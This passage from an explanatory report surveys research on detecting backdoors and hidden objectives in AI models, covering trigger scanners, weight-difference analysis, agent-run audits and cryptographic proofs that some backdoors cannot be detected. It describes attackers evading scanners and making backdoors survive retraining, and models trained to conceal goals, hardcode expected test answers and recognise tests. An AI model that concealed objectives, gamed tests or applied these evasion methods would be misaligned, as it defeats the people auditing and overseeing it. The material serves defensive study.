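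The software company could use this scanner with only the model file. However, the final step needs a measure of bad behaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues built only two, one for fixed outputs and one for insecure code. A backdoor that made a coding agent send out passwords might need a third. They also tested only fixed trigger phrases. The trigger for AISLE's backdoor was the software project the model was working on, so there is no fixed phrase for the model to leak.

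### Comparing the suspect with a clean imitation

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) introduces a scanner that can detect triggers based on meaning. The user starts with a public model they believe is clean, ideally from the same family as the suspect model, and trains it on roughly 10,000 ordinary requests until its activations closely match the suspect's. The requests almost certainly don't include the trigger, so this reference model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor.

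The user then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how far apart they are on each prompt x:

s(x) = Σ ‖h_ref(x) − h_sus(x)‖.

Here h_ref and h_sus are the two models' activations in a given layer, and the sum runs over the layers. A large s(x) means the suspect model processes this prompt in a way the reference model didn't learn from ordinary requests.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on a different theme. One of their test models recited lines by the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the prompts contained that trigger, but the group about Harry Potter in general scored as the most suspicious, and a group about obsession with other fictional franchises also scored far above average. Neither group set off the backdoor, so a tester reading the model's answers would not have noticed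 it.

The actual trigger prompts stood out in all eight backdoored models, by about seven standard deviations or more on one of the two measures. But a user doesn't have those prompts and has to rely on some ordinary prompt being close in meaning to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added a few groups of such prompts to their collection, which probably made the test easier. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning. For two models with such triggers, the top groups were requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks. An auditor could have seen from these that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but not what the trigger was.

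The scanner ranks groups, and some group will rank first even in a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top groups are worrying. The top groups aren't necessarily evidence of sabotage. When Haselhorst and colleagues scanned Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which they had not altered, the top group was politically sensitive topics about China. They traced this to the model's later training but say their method can't show whether anyone intended it.

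Haselhorst and colleagues also let their Harry Potter model write freely 512 times to see how readily it would leak its backdoor. Only one of the outputs had anything to do with the backdoor, probably because the poisoned examples expressed the same obsession in many different words, so there was no single phrase to memorise. Microsoft's approach may miss a backdoor like this, because it can't find a trigger that never appears in the outputs.

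Haselhorst and colleagues sampled the model in one plain way and didn't run Microsoft's full scanner, which uses a special prompt and 510 settings, so their result doesn't show that the scanner fails on the backdoors it was built for. The two methods may work well together. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored all 512 outputs with their own method, the one output related to Harry Potter ranked second.

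### When the attacker knows the scanner

In most of these tests, the attacker made no effort to avoid the scanner. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tested the same scanner both ways. It is a form of weight analysis that tries to name the trigger without ever running the suspect. It subtracts the weights of the public base model and measures how strongly the remaining change, ΔW, acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

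σ(k) = ‖ΔW·xₖ‖,

where xₖ is the base model's internal representation of the token. This figure is of little use by itself, because every fine-tune of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore scanned several clean fine-tunes as well, and calculated how many standard deviations each token's score in the suspect was above its average in those.

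For a model with the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:", the scanner picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified an exact piece of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then played an attacker who knew which layers the scanner reads. When the attacker left only the earliest layers untouched, the scanner still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases. When the attacker kept the backdoor out of every layer the scanner normally reads and disguised this, the scanner succeeded in 0 of 16. Another attacker defeated the scanner by training the model against its formula, and the backdoor worked as well as before.

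Evading detection can make a backdoor less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues trained their Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to those of a clean model, and its backdoor then worked only 13 to 48 per cent of the time. They tested one backdoor with one kind of evasion, so a better attacker might lose less reliability. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) cites earlier work in which attackers made a model's internal activity look normal while it misbehaved.

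*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tested several methods on backdoored versions of one language model with 4 billion weights. Each method compared the backdoored model with its base model and produced ranked lists of tokens. The best method, which compared weights, put a word connected with the backdoor among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 set-ups. The researchers knew which word to look for and a real user wouldn't, so this result isn't a detection rate.

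In tests, an attacker could hide a backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs by training the model to behave like its base model on ordinary text. Other changes hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. No method withstood both kinds of evasion, but a user who runs one scanner of each kind at least makes the attacker evade both at once.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models to answer the trigger phrase normally. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. The method had found a phrase that the model had learned to recognise, so the user would still have to try the phrase to see whether it did harm.

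An attacker can also design a backdoor that works only after the user has adapted the model. Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BadBone* with image models that users customise by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and adds a trained border to every picture. The trigger had no effect without a border, but the two together fooled one of the models 98.66 per cent of the time.

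Yang and colleagues tried six published defences on six models with this backdoor. Three of the defences scan a model for backdoors, and the other three try to remove them. Neural Cleanse, one of the scanners, missed the backdoor in all six models, giving them anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45, below its threshold of 2. A second scanner also missed it in all six, and the third reliably detected it in only two. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, one of the removal defences left the backdoor in place, and another suppressed it only by making the model perform too poorly to use.

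Yang and colleagues ran the three scanners on models that already had their borders, so the trigger would have worked, and the scanners still missed the backdoor. Help Net Security's explanation for the clean scans, that the backdoor was dormant during the checks, therefore can't be the whole one. Since a backdoor can be dormant until a model is fine-tuned or compressed, there is still good reason to scan the model in the form in which it will run.

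### How to read a clean scan

If a scanner reports a possible trigger, the user can try it and see what the model does. The user can't confirm a clean result this way. A clean result should lower the user's suspicion only of the kinds of backdoor that the scanner has caught in tests on similar models.

| Language-model scanner | What the user needs besides the suspect model | Size of models tested, in weights | Triggers tested | Attacker who adapted |
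|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | A set of ordinary questions | 270 million to 14 billion | Fixed phrases | Not tested |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | A clean model, preferably related, and thousands of ordinary prompts | 7 to 9 billion | Topics, moods, phrases and arbitrary strings | Backdoor worked less than half the time |
| Khilar | The base model and about six clean fine-tunes of it | About 360 to 500 million | Fixed phrases | Found the trigger in 0 of 16 at worst |

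None of these tests used a model with more than 14 billion weights, and large open-weight models can have well over 100 billion. Microsoft's scanner only has to run the model, so the software company could probably afford to use it on a larger one, but nobody has measured how many backdoors it would miss there. The type of trigger matters as much as the model's size. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner is useful evidence if the company's main worry is a stranger who fine-tuned a popular model to respond to a secret phrase. It is worth very little if the company fears a government that wants a way into one particular product, because the trigger may then be the product itself.

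Whether the attacker could have known about the scanner depends partly on dates. Someone who planted a backdoor in 2025 couldn't have trained it to evade a scanner published in 2026, and can't alter a file that the company has already downloaded. The company should therefore keep the file and its hash, and scan the file again when better scanners appear. A new version from the same source lacks this advantage, because an attacker may have designed it to evade the latest scanners.

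The bank is in a weaker position with Snoogle because Snoogle can run every published scanner on its classifier before delivery and adjust the backdoor until the classifier passes. If it did, a clean result from a well-known scanner would be weak evidence that the classifier has no backdoor.

The bank could make evasion harder by building its own scanner, provided the contract gives it the weights. Loan classifiers are small and take little compute to train, so the bank could train a few dozen with Snoogle's architecture, plant different backdoors in half of them, and train the scanner to tell the two groups apart by their weights. Reese and colleagues report that 20 example models were enough for an AUC above 0.95 on small networks that sort pictures of clothing. Snoogle couldn't test its classifier against a scanner it had never seen, though it could still guess what kind of figures the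 scanner would use. The scanner would also have learned only from backdoors the bank's staff had thought of.

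## Auditing behaviour, explanations and inner workings

An audit is broader than a scan because it is an open-ended investigation to find behaviour nobody has disclosed. The auditor may talk to the model, study its activations, search its training data, or start by asking why the model made one particular decision.

### Explaining one loan decision

Suppose the bank's classifier scores each application from 0 to 1, and one applicant gets 0.20. LIME and SHAP are two popular methods for estimating how much each field contributed to that score. Both need only query access.

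LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the application, sends them to the classifier f, and fits a simple weighted sum g to the results. It chooses g to minimise

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, and π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The multipliers in g are the explanation. The classifier may be very complicated overall, but g only has to imitate it near this one applicant.

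SHAP divides the score among the fields with a rule from game theory. Suppose the application has only two fields, branch and income. With both fields filled in at random from other applications, the average score is 0.60. Restoring only the applicant's branch gives 0.25, restoring only the income gives 0.65, and restoring both gives the actual 0.20. SHAP averages the effect of restoring the branch first and restoring it second:

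φ(branch) = ½[(0.25 − 0.60) + (0.20 − 0.65)] = −0.40.

The same calculation gives zero for income, so the branch accounts for the whole drop from 0.60 to 0.20. A loan officer who sees this will ask why the branch should matter. The bank may have discovered from one rejected application that the model relies on a shortcut.

Neither method is likely to expose Snoogle's backdoor. The backdoor plays no part in decisions on ordinary applications, so even a perfect explanation of one wouldn't reveal it. If the bank happened to examine an approval that Snoogle had sold, SHAP would replace the requested amount with other amounts. This would stop the trigger from working, so SHAP would attribute much of the approval to the amount. Lenders expect the amount to matter, so this would look normal.

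A dishonest maker can also falsify the explanations. LIME and SHAP test a classifier on artificial applications, which often look different from real ones. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building classifiers that decided real cases by race or sex but switched to a harmless rule when an input looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless rule. Later researchers found that explanation methods often give different explanations for the same decision even when nobody is cheating. The bank can use these methods to look for honest mistakes, but a reassuring explanation is weak evidence that Snoogle is honest.

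### A hidden objective

Researchers test whether audits work by planting a behaviour in a model and giving the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Marks's group made a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the reward model, even where the scoring was faulty. The group first trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed 52 things that reward models supposedly score highly, such as chocolate in recipes. Some were harmful,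 such as not advising people to see a doctor. The group then trained the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal that it was doing so.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) note in *AuditBench* that three of four teams of human auditors found the objective. Those three teams had the weights and the training data. Between them they searched the data, tried unusual prompts and studied the model's activations. The fourth team had only query access and did not find the objective.

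Only one team lost, and it had neither the weights nor the training data, so the result can't show which of the two it needed. It is still often cited as a case for giving auditors the weights. Later work with AI agents as auditors suggests that the data mattered a great deal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents in an earlier study succeeded with a tool for reading activations when its makers had built it using the model's own training data, but failed when the makers had used other text without the invented documents.

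Having more data doesn't always help. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, agents that could search only the early training text did better than agents that could search all the training data. The second group tended to assume that the fault came from the later training and searched mainly that data, but the documents about the Oxford study were in the early text.

The software company has the weights but not the training data, and those agents failed with the same access. The bank may be better off if it supplied the loan records itself, although Snoogle could have added examples that the bank never saw.

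### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

One model with one objective is a narrow test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others depend on the context, such as favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, or giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. Another, which would worry the software company in particular, appears when the model is given a programming problem that can't be solved. The model writes code that merely returns the answers the tests expect, and presents it as a complete solution.

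The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others with 40,000 invented documents describing it. The models then often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that concealed the behaviour. The other also used revealing answers as examples of what to avoid, and it produced models that disclosed less.

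The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 audits of each model with each set of tools.

| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Query access | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Control of the text format | 58.0% |
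| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | Control of the text format | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with a helper | Control of the text format | 51.6% |
| Records of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | Query access | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to push the model towards honesty | Weight access | 22.3% |

The three best methods require control over how the text reaches the model, but they don't involve reading the weights. Many online services don't allow that control. A company that runs the model on its own machines can use all three methods.

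The same three methods beat ordinary chat only when the agent had a helper model, partly because it used them poorly without one. In two-thirds of the audits where the agent could have had the audited model continue raw text, it never did. Altering the activations made audits worse because models then reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

An audit can find behaviour that depends on context, as it did with the model that praised only Anthropic's staff. Ordinary chat seldom exposed this behaviour, and tools that read or altered activations did not help. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some of the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. It found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. The invented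 users reflected the model's tendency to reproduce training examples, which Microsoft's scanner also exploits.

Tools for reading activations helped with some models. A sparse autoencoder, one such tool, breaks activations into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular subject. With it, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 audits of a model biased against AI regulation, up from 1 of 16. For the model that cheated on programming tests, the tool identified features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easier to find evidence of a behaviour than to work out from it what the behaviour is.

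The training method had a large effect on how often audits succeeded. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of audits of the easiest group, which learned from documents and then only from examples of secret-keeping answers. It succeeded in 22.2 per cent of audits of the hardest group, which learned from demonstrations and then from examples of both secret-keeping answers and revealing answers to avoid. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker would have good reason to use the method that is harder to audit, since demonstrations are also the obvious way to plant a backdoor in a coding model.

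Suppose the software company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its model has a hidden behaviour of this kind. If an audit would find such a behaviour 22 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance only to 8 per cent. With a 58 per cent detection rate, the chance falls to about 4.5 per cent.

The real false-alarm rate is unknown, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent was told to identify it. A company auditing a downloaded model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. None of the 14 behaviours depends on a secret phrase, so these success rates don't apply to a backdoor triggered by one. A stronger auditor than Haiku 4.5 might well do better.

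### How the auditor's instructions change the result

Petri, the auditing program in the table, uses one language model to invent a scenario and play both the user and the software around the model under test. Other models then grade the conversation. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied how much the grades depend on the material available to the auditor.

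They tested for reward hacking, among other behaviours, which here meant using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. They used two auditor models and two target models, ran about 20 audits for each combination, and graded the behaviour from 1 to 10. When Grok 4.5 was the auditor, the average grades were 4.8 for one target and 3.9 for the other. When it also had a real software project to draw on, the averages fell to 1.3 and 1.8.

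Other material had the opposite effect. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor, records of the target's earlier attempts at similar tasks raised one average from 1.7 to 6.1. A short summary of the benchmark those tasks came from produced most of this increase on its own, probably by giving the auditor a better idea of what to try. When Slater and colleagues described reward hacking in different words, the records no longer made a difference. They found no consistent effect on two other behaviours, following harmful instructions and giving in to a user who wants a bad code change.

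The software company may want to give an auditor its own code to make the audit more like real work. A lower grade could then mean that the model behaves better in realistic settings, or that the auditor set less inventive traps. Slater and colleagues couldn't tell which was true. The company should therefore audit with and without its own code, use more than one auditor model, and compare two coding models only if it has audited both in the same way.

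### Working back from the harm to the trigger

An auditor who can't guess a trigger may still be able to guess what an attacker would want the model to do. For a coding model, writing insecure code and sending out passwords are obvious candidates. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful output and tried to work back to its trigger, in cases where the trigger was defined by meaning rather than by an exact phrase.

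Their most successful method takes ordinary prompts x and looks for a change to the model's activations that makes it give the harmful reply y anyway. It builds the change out of a sparse autoencoder's features, using as few of them as possible, by minimising

−log p(y | x, Dv) + λ·|v|.

Here v lists how much of each feature to add, D converts the features into activations, and p is the probability of the reply after the change. λ sets how strongly the search favours using few features. If adding the feature for fruit produces the reply, the trigger is probably related to fruit.

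This worked on three simple backdoors in a model with 8 billion weights. One made the model refuse to answer whenever fruit came up, and another was triggered only when fruit and snow sports came up together. Hua planted the third as a blind test, and Qin, who knew only the reply it produced, worked out that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic-sounding language.

All three backdoors produced a fixed sentence that hinted at the trigger. This probably made the search easier, although the words "I won't answer" were enough for the fruit backdoor. The methods failed on a more realistic model, which had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The search started from the banana warning and found changes that produced it, but none were recognisably connected with peanuts. The search also failed to work back from the names Phobos and Deimos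 to Mars in an unaltered model.

AISLE's backdoor responds to a particular software project, which is the sort of trigger this method is meant to find. But insecure code can be written in many ways, so the auditor would have to choose one example as y, and the model might never write that example. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the method and encourage others to continue.

### Putting activations into words

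Features have to be interpreted one by one, which is slow and leaves room for mistakes. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two copies of the model under study. The first, V, turns an activation h into a short text. The second, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

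‖h − R(V(h))‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important, R can't restore it. The finished tools accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

The tool helped researchers investigate a fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

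The descriptions are often wrong in their details. They may mention a document or quote a sentence that isn't in the text the model was processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specific claims, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several places in the text. They could check this only for claims about the text. Claims about what the model was computing are much harder to check because nobody has an independent record of it.

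Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports tests of the tool on the model that Marks's group had trained to please its reward model. AI agents without the training data found the hidden objective in 12 to 15 per cent of audits when they had the tool. Without the tool, they succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other tools for reading activations. This is the best evidence so far that someone who has only the weights can find a concealed objective.

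Agents can repeat an audit many times. If each audit has a 12 per cent chance of success and the audits are independent, at least one of twenty would succeed about 92 per cent of the time. The company would then have to work out which of the twenty reports, if any, was right. This may be worth the expense, because checking a specific suspicion is usually easier than thinking of it. The tool is expensive to train, but Anthropic has released trained versions for several popular open-weight models.

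Anthropic also used the tool to estimate how often a model's activations suggest that it is processing a test. For Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's descriptions indicated this on 26 per cent of problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1 per cent of the real conversations examined. These percentages are rough, but the difference is a problem for any audit, because if a model can distinguish a test from real use, an attacker can make it misbehave only when it recognises real use.

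An auditor can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this written reasoning may become less informative, because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey considers translating a model's activations into text a promising approach, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. But the interpretability team doesn't think these tools are reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

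### Whether understanding would settle the question

Snoogle couldn't hide its backdoor in a classifier whose workings the bank could understand. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay from October 2026, argues more generally that solving interpretability would solve many of the hardest problems in AI safety, or bring a solution much closer. Developers could then find the parts of a model responsible for deception and weaken them, and could monitor the model's workings while people used it. The essay also says researchers are still very far from this.

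*God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how earlier maps of models' features turned out to be vaguer than they had seemed. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Different teams mapped the same model and got different results. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team described its move away from full reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult.

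Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on Cammarata's work, quotes Cammarata's estimates for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which count the two "poles" of each neuron separately: about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata also argues that the work gets easier as it proceeds, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it. If that is right, a planted rule might stand out because it doesn't fit. The commentary calls the work an important advance but says some of the reaction to it has been exaggerated.

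If 2 per cent of poles remain unexplained, a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, has about 40,000 that an attacker could use. An attack like Lazarus needs only a handful of neurons. Knowing a neuron's main function isn't enough either, because a backdoor could use a rare side effect of a neuron that seems well understood. The rarely active neurons that Lazarus uses are also hard to explain by looking at what activates them. An auditor could examine those neurons more closely, but an attacker who expected this would choose others.

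Partial understanding is still valuable when a fault is accidental. The cause of the Russian answers was active in the cases the researchers were studying, and nobody had tried to hide it. But a backdoor may leave hardly any trace in the activations until its trigger appears, so even a tool that describes activations accurately could miss it.

Cammarata's findings also concern networks that developers trained in the normal way, whereas Snoogle can set some of its classifier's weights by hand and make the network as tangled as it likes. Cryptographers have proved that in certain kinds of model, a backdoor can go undetected even by an inspector who has every weight.

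## Why inspection cannot always rule out tampering

Researchers used to call a backdoor undetectable when the scanners they had tried failed to find it. Someone would then build a better scanner, and someone else would build an attack that evaded it. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some kinds of model, no feasible test, including tests nobody has invented yet, can rule out a backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights. How much this should worry the bank depends on how they define a backdoor and a test.

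### Train, Backdoor and Activate

Their definition involves three procedures. Train is the honest one, which the bank believes it is paying for. It takes examples and returns a classifier f. Backdoor is the procedure Snoogle secretly runs instead. It takes the same examples and returns a classifier g together with a key. Activate is what Snoogle runs for a paying customer. It takes an application x and the key, and returns an altered application x′ such that

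‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and g(x′) = −g(x).

Here +1 means approval, −1 means refusal, ‖x − x′‖ measures how much the two applications differ, and γ is the largest difference allowed.

The backdoor is undetectable if nobody can tell the products of Backdoor from the products of Train. Imagine a referee who tosses a coin, runs one of the two procedures depending on the result, and gives the classifier to a tester T, who answers "clean" or "backdoored". The tester's advantage is

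|Pr(T answers "backdoored" on g) − Pr(T answers "backdoored" on f)|.

A tester who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The two kinds of classifier are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester's advantage is negligible. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a number n, the security parameter, which works like the length of a key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An advantage is negligible if, as n grows, it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other power of n. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed, for instance by trying every possible key, but Snoogle can choose n large enough to make this impractical.

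The definition of undetectability has two versions, one for testers with query access and one for testers with weight access. In both, the backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, because a tester could use a noticeably lower test score to tell them apart. Any undetectable backdoor therefore gives Snoogle a good test score without extra work.

### A classifier that checks signatures

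In a simple backdoor, Snoogle treats an application as a long string of bits, divides the string into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The secret bit determines whether the number of ones in that group must be odd or even. If all n groups pass this check, the classifier ignores the applicant's merits and gives the answer encoded in one reserved bit. An ordinary application passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ, but Snoogle can make any application pass by changing at most one bit per group, then set the reserved bit to choose the answer. However, anyone who reads the weights can see the secret bits and use the backdoor too.

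Goldwasser and colleagues remove this weakness with a digital signature. As with signed model files, a private key produces signatures and a public key checks them. Snoogle puts only the public key in the classifier. It divides each application into the main content w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a stretch of bits σ long enough to hold a signature. The backdoored classifier is then

g(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature on (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

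To sell an approval, Snoogle sets y to "approve", signs w and y with the private key, and has the customer put the signature in σ.

If nobody can forge signatures, a tester who can only send applications to g can't distinguish it from f. The two classifiers give different answers only on applications that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found such an application without Snoogle's help would have forged a signature. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

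The signature also protects Snoogle's business. Seeing valid signatures doesn't help anyone forge a new one, so a customer who has bought a hundred doctored applications still can't doctor another.

The loan example ignores how much space the signature needs. Changing the last two digits of an amount, as from 20,000 to 20,013, allows only 100 combinations, so the bank could try them all. Common signatures are several hundred bits long, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the input is longer than the signature. Snoogle would therefore have to spread the signature over many details that hardly affect the decision, such as the spelling and spacing of an address. A form with five short, strictly formatted fields may not have enough room.

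A bank with access to the model's weights is much better able to detect the backdoor. The signature check runs separately alongside the original classifier, and ordinary training wouldn't produce one, so an inspector can find it even without being able to trigger the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a signature check that fits into four layers and looks more like part of a trained network, but they couldn't prove that an inspector would miss it.

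### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

To survive a reading of the weights, a backdoored classifier can't contain any extra mechanism. Goldwasser and colleagues managed this for a training method called Random Fourier Features, which produces classifiers of the form

f(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(rᵢ·x + bᵢ)) ).

Each rᵢ is a list of random numbers from the normal distribution, and rᵢ·x is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by the corresponding number in x. Each bᵢ is a random shift. Training changes only the output weights wᵢ.

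Snoogle first picks a secret list of numbers s as its key. It then draws every rᵢ in such a way that rᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. To use the backdoor, a customer adds s to the application. If rᵢ·s is k + ½, the angle inside the cosine grows by 2π(k + ½), which is (2k + 1)π, and

cos(θ + (2k + 1)π) = −cos θ.

Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision flips unless it was nearly a tie. This works for any output weights, so Snoogle can train them honestly on the bank's data.

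An inspector who knew s could calculate rᵢ·s for each i and immediately detect the tampering. Without s, the inspector would have to find the one direction in which the random lists fall into thin parallel layers. This distribution is called "Gaussian pancakes" because of those layers. In all other directions, the lists look like ordinary random numbers.

Detecting the layers is a version of a problem called continuous learning with errors. In 2021 Joan Bruna and colleagues showed that an efficient solution to this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and a short vector is a short step from one point to another. Cryptographers believe that finding the shortest ones is hard even for quantum computers.

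Snoogle wouldn't need unusual tools to build this backdoor. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) describes an implementation that uses two standard Python libraries. The paper's statistical tests detected no difference between the weights and outputs of backdoored and clean models. A few tests can't confirm that every efficient test would fail to detect the backdoor, but the work is evidence that it is practical to build.

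This backdoor has a commercial drawback. Every customer adds the same s, so any customer can find s by subtracting the original application from the altered one, and then resell it. If the bank obtained one such pair, it could also find s, check it against the weights and prove that Snoogle had tampered with them. Collins and colleagues also note that adding s makes sense only if the inputs are continuous quantities. The backdoor therefore suits images or sound better than a loan form, which includes text such as street names.

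A similar backdoor works in a network with one layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The honest version gives the units random weights and approves an application if their average output is above a threshold. Snoogle draws the weights so that they vary slightly more in a secret direction v:

rᵢ ~ N(0, I + θvvᵀ).

N(0, I) is the standard normal distribution, and θ sets the amount of extra variation. Only a few entries of v are nonzero. When a ReLU unit receives normally distributed numbers with standard deviation σ, its average output is σ/√(2π). Adding a multiple of v to an application makes the units' inputs vary more, which raises their average output above the threshold. This method can only turn refusals into approvals, which is the only change Snoogle's customers want.

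Spotting the extra variation requires solving sparse PCA, a problem researchers believe to be hard. The guarantee is somewhat weaker than for Fourier features. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that a tester's advantage tends to zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense.

In both random-weight backdoors, Snoogle follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. It could even show the bank those numbers, because they look random to anyone without the key. Evidence that Snoogle ran the right procedure on the right data therefore wouldn't rule out a backdoor unless it also showed where the random numbers came from.

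### Robustness certificates

Instead of looking for a backdoor, the bank might want a certificate of robustness, which guarantees that changing an application by less than some limit cannot alter the decision. Researchers have developed methods that give such guarantees for some models.

Suppose a training procedure always produced perfectly robust classifiers, and a tampered version of it planted an undetectable backdoor. Every input to a backdoored classifier would have a close neighbour that received the opposite decision. If an efficient certifier passed the honest classifiers and failed the backdoored ones, it could tell them apart, so the backdoor would not be undetectable. An efficient certifier must therefore either pass nearly all of the backdoored classifiers along with the honest ones or reject nearly all of the honest ones.

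This argument applies to every training procedure if the certifier can only query the model, because the signature backdoor works with all of them. If the certifier can read the weights, the argument applies only to kinds of model that can hide a backdoor from someone who reads them. In both cases it covers only changes to the input that are at least as large as the backdoor needs, so a certificate against much smaller changes could still be sound.

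### Training the backdoor away

The bank could also train the classifier a little further to try to damage any backdoor, but this would usually fail against a signature backdoor. For any application the bank can produce, the signature check stays off and small changes to its weights don't affect the output. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the error, so it leaves these unchanged.

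Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can make any network immune to further training by gradient descent, the standard method. The trainer combines three copies of the network, making it about three times as large, and takes the majority vote of their outputs. A small change to any one weight affects at most one vote, so it never changes the result. Every weight therefore has zero measured effect on the error, and gradient descent changes nothing however long it runs.

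An inspector would notice three identical copies, and a bank should become suspicious if retraining had no effect. The construction is more useful as a warning that a backdoor can easily be made to survive further training. It is not known whether the random-weight backdoors survive training of the whole network. Retraining only the output weights of a Fourier-feature classifier wouldn't remove the backdoor, because it flips the classifier's output whatever those weights are.

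### Extending the proofs to modern networks

Hardly anyone today would use a single layer of random weights for a demanding task, so several groups have tried to extend the results to networks in common use. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended them to a class of neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still works but nobody can learn how. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) object that this technique is far from practical. They also point out that the result requires even untampered models to contain obfuscated programs, which no ordinary developer would include.

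Bogdanov and colleagues' own result applies to deep networks. The first layer must be a random matrix A that compresses an input of n numbers into m numbers and stays fixed during training. The trainer picks a secret list z whose n entries are all +1 or −1, and draws each row of A so that its product with z is almost zero. Then

A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax,

and the rest of the network receives almost the same numbers for x + z as for x.

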